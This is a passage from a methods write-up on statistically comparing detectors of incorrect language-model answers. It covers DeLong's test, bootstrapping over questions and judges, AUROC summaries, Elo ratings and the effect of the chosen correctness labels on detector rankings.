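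### Testing the difference between two detectors

An evaluator comparing two detectors should score them on the same answers, because their chance errors are then largely shared, and report an interval for the difference in AUROC. Suppose the AUROCs are 0.80 and 0.76, each with a standard error of 0.02. If the chance errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.1) × 0.02, or about 0.009. The 95% interval for the difference then runs from about 0.02 to 0.06. It excludes zero, even though the detectors' separate 95% intervals, 0.76 to 0.84 and 0.72 to 0.80, overlap.

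DeLong's test, which Elizabeth DeLong and two colleagues published in 1988, estimates this standard error directly. For each incorrect answer, it takes the share of correct answers that score lower under detector A and subtracts the same share under detector B. Call the result v. For each correct answer, it takes the share of incorrect answers that score higher under A and subtracts the share under B. Call this w. The average of v and the average of w both equal the difference in AUROC, and with m incorrect and n correct answers:

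variance of the difference = (variance of v)/m + (variance of w)/n

Suppose that there are 600 incorrect and 400 correct answers, and that v and w have standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.30. The standard error is then √(0.1225/600 + 0.09/400), or 0.021, so a measured lead of 0.05 has a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.09.

DeLong's test accounts for random variation in which questions the dataset contains, but it assumes the labels are correct. In the earlier example where a rule rejected every long correct answer, a detector with no skill scored 0.83 and a good one scored 0.70. With thousands of answers, that difference would be highly significant under DeLong's test. More data would only narrow the confidence interval around a difference that has the wrong sign.

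To include variation between judges, the evaluator can resample questions and judges together:

1. Draw as many questions as the dataset contains, with replacement, and keep each question's answer, scores and labels together.
2. Draw judges from the panel, also with replacement, and use the same judges for both detectors.
3. With each judge's labels, compute both AUROCs on the drawn questions and subtract one from the other. Average these differences over the judges.
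4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval for the difference.

SQuAD and CoQA contain several questions about each passage, so the evaluator should draw whole passages from them rather than individual questions. If two tested models answered the same questions, the evaluator should include both models' answers to each question drawn.

Published intervals cover only part of this variation. Ielanskyi and colleagues resample only the judges, not the questions. Cherif computes intervals for differences by resampling nine combinations of model and dataset. These intervals show how much the lead varies between combinations, but the combinations aren't independent because all four models answered the same questions.

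Resampling questions and judges together also shows whether more questions or more judges would reduce the uncertainty more. Suppose one detector's lead over another has a standard error of 0.010 from the questions and varies between judges with a standard deviation of 0.015. With one judge, the total standard error is √(0.010² + 0.015²), or 0.018. Collecting many more questions could reduce it only to 0.015, while averaging over four judges would reduce it to about 0.0125.

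This calculation assumes that the judges vary independently. Eleven of the sixteen configurations used by Ielanskyi and colleagues are versions of Llama 3, so drawing configurations at random would mostly select that family. Drawing a family first and then a configuration within it would be better, but three families are too few for a precise interval. The interval also leaves out any error that all the judges share. If a claim is about only one named judge, the evaluator can resample the questions alone and report having done so.

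An evaluator who compares many detectors should also name the main comparison in advance and present the others as exploratory. Six detectors form 15 pairs, and comparing every pair on six combinations of model and dataset with two sets of labels gives 180 differences. Even if all the detectors were equally good, about nine of the 95% intervals for these differences would exclude zero by chance.

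### Two claims from one table

The results for prompts without worked examples in *The Illusion of Progress* show how much the wording of a claim should depend on the labels. The table gives semantic entropy's AUROC minus each rival's, so a positive number means semantic entropy did better.

| Model and dataset | Length-normalised entropy: ROUGE-L labels | Length-normalised entropy: judge's labels | EigenScore: ROUGE-L labels | EigenScore: judge's labels |
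|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | +0.257 | +0.137 | −0.038 | +0.056 |
| Llama, SQuAD | +0.149 | +0.094 | −0.013 | +0.067 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | +0.206 | +0.196 | +0.017 | +0.098 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | +0.118 | +0.084 | −0.037 | +0.060 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | +0.050 | +0.044 | −0.019 | +0.053 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | +0.140 | +0.111 | −0.049 | +0.055 |
| Mean | +0.153 | +0.111 | −0.023 | +0.065 |

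The results support this claim about length-normalised entropy: "Without worked examples, semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.26 higher than that of length-normalised entropy in all six combinations of model and dataset, whether the labels came from ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 or from GPT-4o-mini."

A claim about EigenScore has to include the disagreement between the two kinds of labels: "Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than EigenScore in all six combinations with a judge's labels, but in only one with ROUGE-L's." It's reasonable to add that the judge's result deserves more trust, because the judge's labels agreed far better with people's, but readers should know that the conclusion depends on which labels are used.

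The paper reports single runs without intervals, so the chance error has to be estimated. Given the number of questions and the share labelled wrong, each difference probably has a standard error of roughly 0.01, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the detectors' chance errors. By this estimate, chance can't explain any of the leads over length-normalised entropy or any of the six leads over EigenScore under the judge. The differences of −0.013 and −0.019 under ROUGE-L could be due to chance, and +0.017 is borderline. Resampling the paper's stored scores and labels would give proper intervals.

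Six wins out of six are weaker evidence than they appear because the six combinations are not independent. Both models answered the same questions, and the leads share a cause in how the two methods work. The 1/32 probability that one detector or the other would win six independent coin tosses therefore doesn't apply. The results support a claim about these models and datasets much better than one about language models in general.

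The claim also needs to keep the words "without worked examples". With five worked examples and the judge's labels, length-normalised entropy scores 0.732 on Llama's answers to NQ-Open and EigenScore scores 0.744, both above semantic entropy's 0.730. Semantic entropy beats both methods on the other five combinations of model and dataset. With ROUGE-L labels, length-normalised entropy has a higher average than semantic entropy on Mistral's answers, 0.754 against 0.750.

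As noted earlier, the researchers may have chosen the direction of each score separately for each result in this paper. That would not weaken the claim about length-normalised entropy if they used semantic entropy in its normal direction. The published values for length-normalised entropy would come from the better of its two directions, so its values in the normal direction could not be higher.

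### Why changes belong in AUROC points

A difference of 0.05 in AUROC means that a detector correctly orders five more pairs in every hundred. A percentage change, such as the published drop of 45.9%, is harder to interpret.

Equal differences in AUROC points aren't always equally important. A fall in AUROC from 0.95 to 0.90 doubles the share of pairs that the detector ranks in the wrong order, while a fall from 0.65 to 0.60 raises it by only a seventh. Reporting both AUROCs alongside the difference lets readers see this.

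### Summaries of many results

A list of AUROCs for every detector, model, dataset and correctness function is hard to read, so most papers summarise it. The table summarises the same results from *The Illusion of Progress* in three common ways. The last column gives each detector's lowest AUROC across the six combinations and both sets of labels.

| Detector | Mean AUROC, ROUGE-L | Mean AUROC, judge | Mean rank, ROUGE-L | Mean rank, judge | Lowest AUROC |
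|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.767 | 0.736 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.701 |
| EigenScore | 0.790 | 0.671 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 0.638 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.625 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 0.511 |
| Perplexity | 0.726 | 0.648 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0.500 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.613 | 0.625 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.521 |
| LogDet | 0.612 | 0.532 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 0.508 |

Mean AUROC keeps the size of the differences between detectors, but one extreme result can dominate it. Mean rank discards the size of the differences, so it can hide a very poor result. Under ROUGE-L, eRank and EigenScore tie on mean rank, although eRank's AUROC on Mistral's answers to SQuAD is 0.518, barely above chance. That result lowers eRank by only a few places, and its four first places make up for the drop.

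The evaluator can also compute the rank correlation between the detector rankings that two correctness functions produce. For ROUGE-L and the judge, it ranges from 0.06 on Mistral's answers to TriviaQA to 0.89 on Llama's. On Mistral's answers to SQuAD, the correlation is high, at 0.83, but the top detector still changes from EigenScore to semantic entropy. Evaluators who report this correlation should therefore also say whether the top detector stayed the same.

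The most demanding summary of the evidence that one detector beats another is the first detector's smallest lead under any correctness function in the set. Semantic entropy's smallest lead is +0.044 over length-normalised entropy and −0.049 over EigenScore. A positive smallest lead strongly supports the claim, but a single very poor correctness function can make the smallest lead negative for almost any pair of detectors.

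Combining the answers from all datasets before computing AUROC is riskier than averaging the separate AUROCs. Cherif compared self-evaluation, in which a model rates its confidence in its own answer, with self-consistency, which measures agreement between five sampled answers. Self-evaluation had the higher AUROC on the combined answers (0.688 to 0.638), but self-consistency had the higher average AUROC across combinations of model and dataset (0.686 to 0.627).

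This can happen because the share of wrong answers differed so much between datasets. It was 93% on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on the multiple-choice science questions. As a result, about 87% of the pairs in the combined AUROC match a wrong answer from one dataset with a correct answer from another. A detector can order many of those pairs correctly by giving higher scores to everything from the harder dataset, even if it can't tell correct answers from wrong ones within either dataset.

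### Elo ratings

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose summarising results with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every detector starts at 1000. A program picks a combination of model and dataset and two detectors at random, and the one with the higher AUROC wins the game. Before each game, the ratings imply a chance that detector A will win:

expected result for A = 1/(1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

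A's rating then changes by 2 × (actual result − expected result), where a win is 1 and a loss is 0, and B's changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the two ratings are equal, the winner gains one point. A detector rated 400 points above its opponent gains 0.18 points for a win and loses 1.82 for a defeat. The program runs 100,000 games and averages each detector's rating over the last 1,000.

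A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one that the higher-rated detector will have the higher AUROC on a given model and dataset. Unlike average ranks, Elo ratings can compare detectors tested on only partly overlapping tasks. Ielanskyi and colleagues publish separate ratings for question answering, code and other groups of tasks, and include a random detector. They found that every method did poorly on models without instruction tuning, because the random detector rated highly on them.

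The ratings don't reflect the size of each win. Suppose A beats B by 0.001 AUROC on nine datasets and loses by 0.20 on the tenth. A's rating would be about 380 points higher, although B's mean AUROC is higher by 0.019. The variance over the last 1,000 games measures how much the ratings fluctuate during the calculation, not how uncertain the AUROCs are.

A detector that wins every game has no stable rating, because each win raises it a little. Semantic entropy would win every game under the judge's labels in the table above, so its final rating would depend on how many games the program played.

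The choice of experiments also affects the result. Ielanskyi and colleagues list nine combinations of model and dataset for COLLIE, a constrained-writing task, and only two for TriviaQA, a standard trivia dataset. If the program draws all combinations equally often, COLLIE has more than four times the weight of TriviaQA in the overall rating.

Elo ratings can hide a disagreement between correctness functions. Against EigenScore, semantic entropy wins one of six games under ROUGE-L and all six under the judge. Pooling these twelve games would put semantic entropy about 58 points ahead, which would look like a small, general advantage even though the two sets of labels give nearly opposite results. Ratings should therefore be computed separately for each correctness function.

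### How much weight a poor correctness function deserves

The same problem arises with any average over correctness functions. Semantic entropy's mean lead over EigenScore is −0.023 under ROUGE-L and +0.065 under the judge, which average to +0.021 with equal weights. Adding two more word-overlap scores that behaved like ROUGE-L would lower the average to −0.001, even though near-copies of a poor correctness function add no evidence about the detectors.

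Results under poor correctness functions are still worth reporting because they allow comparison with older work, and a large change under them can reveal that a detector relies on length. But Santilli and colleagues found that ROUGE-L F1 at 0.5 agreed with people no better than chance on full-sentence answers. A reversal under such labels is little reason to doubt a detector, so these results should appear in the table but not in the average or the worst case.

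An evaluator can set a minimum agreement in advance, close to the agreement between two people, and check on the human-labelled sample that each function doesn't reject long correct answers more often than short ones. The evaluator has to apply this rule to each dataset separately, because a threshold that works on SimpleQA can fail on TriviaQA. The rule is simpler than weighting each function by its kappa, which would only look more precise. Kappa doesn't measure whether errors depend on a detector's score, and in the earlier invented example a judge with a kappa of 0.95 still reversed a comparison.

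A strict minimum may leave only judges, which tend to make the same mistakes, so ROUGE-L recall could be worth keeping as an exception. In the study by Santilli and colleagues, it agreed with people somewhat less well than the judge did, but its errors come from matching words, not from false information a language model has learned. If a detector leads under both ROUGE-L recall and the judges, its lead is less likely to come from an error the judges share.
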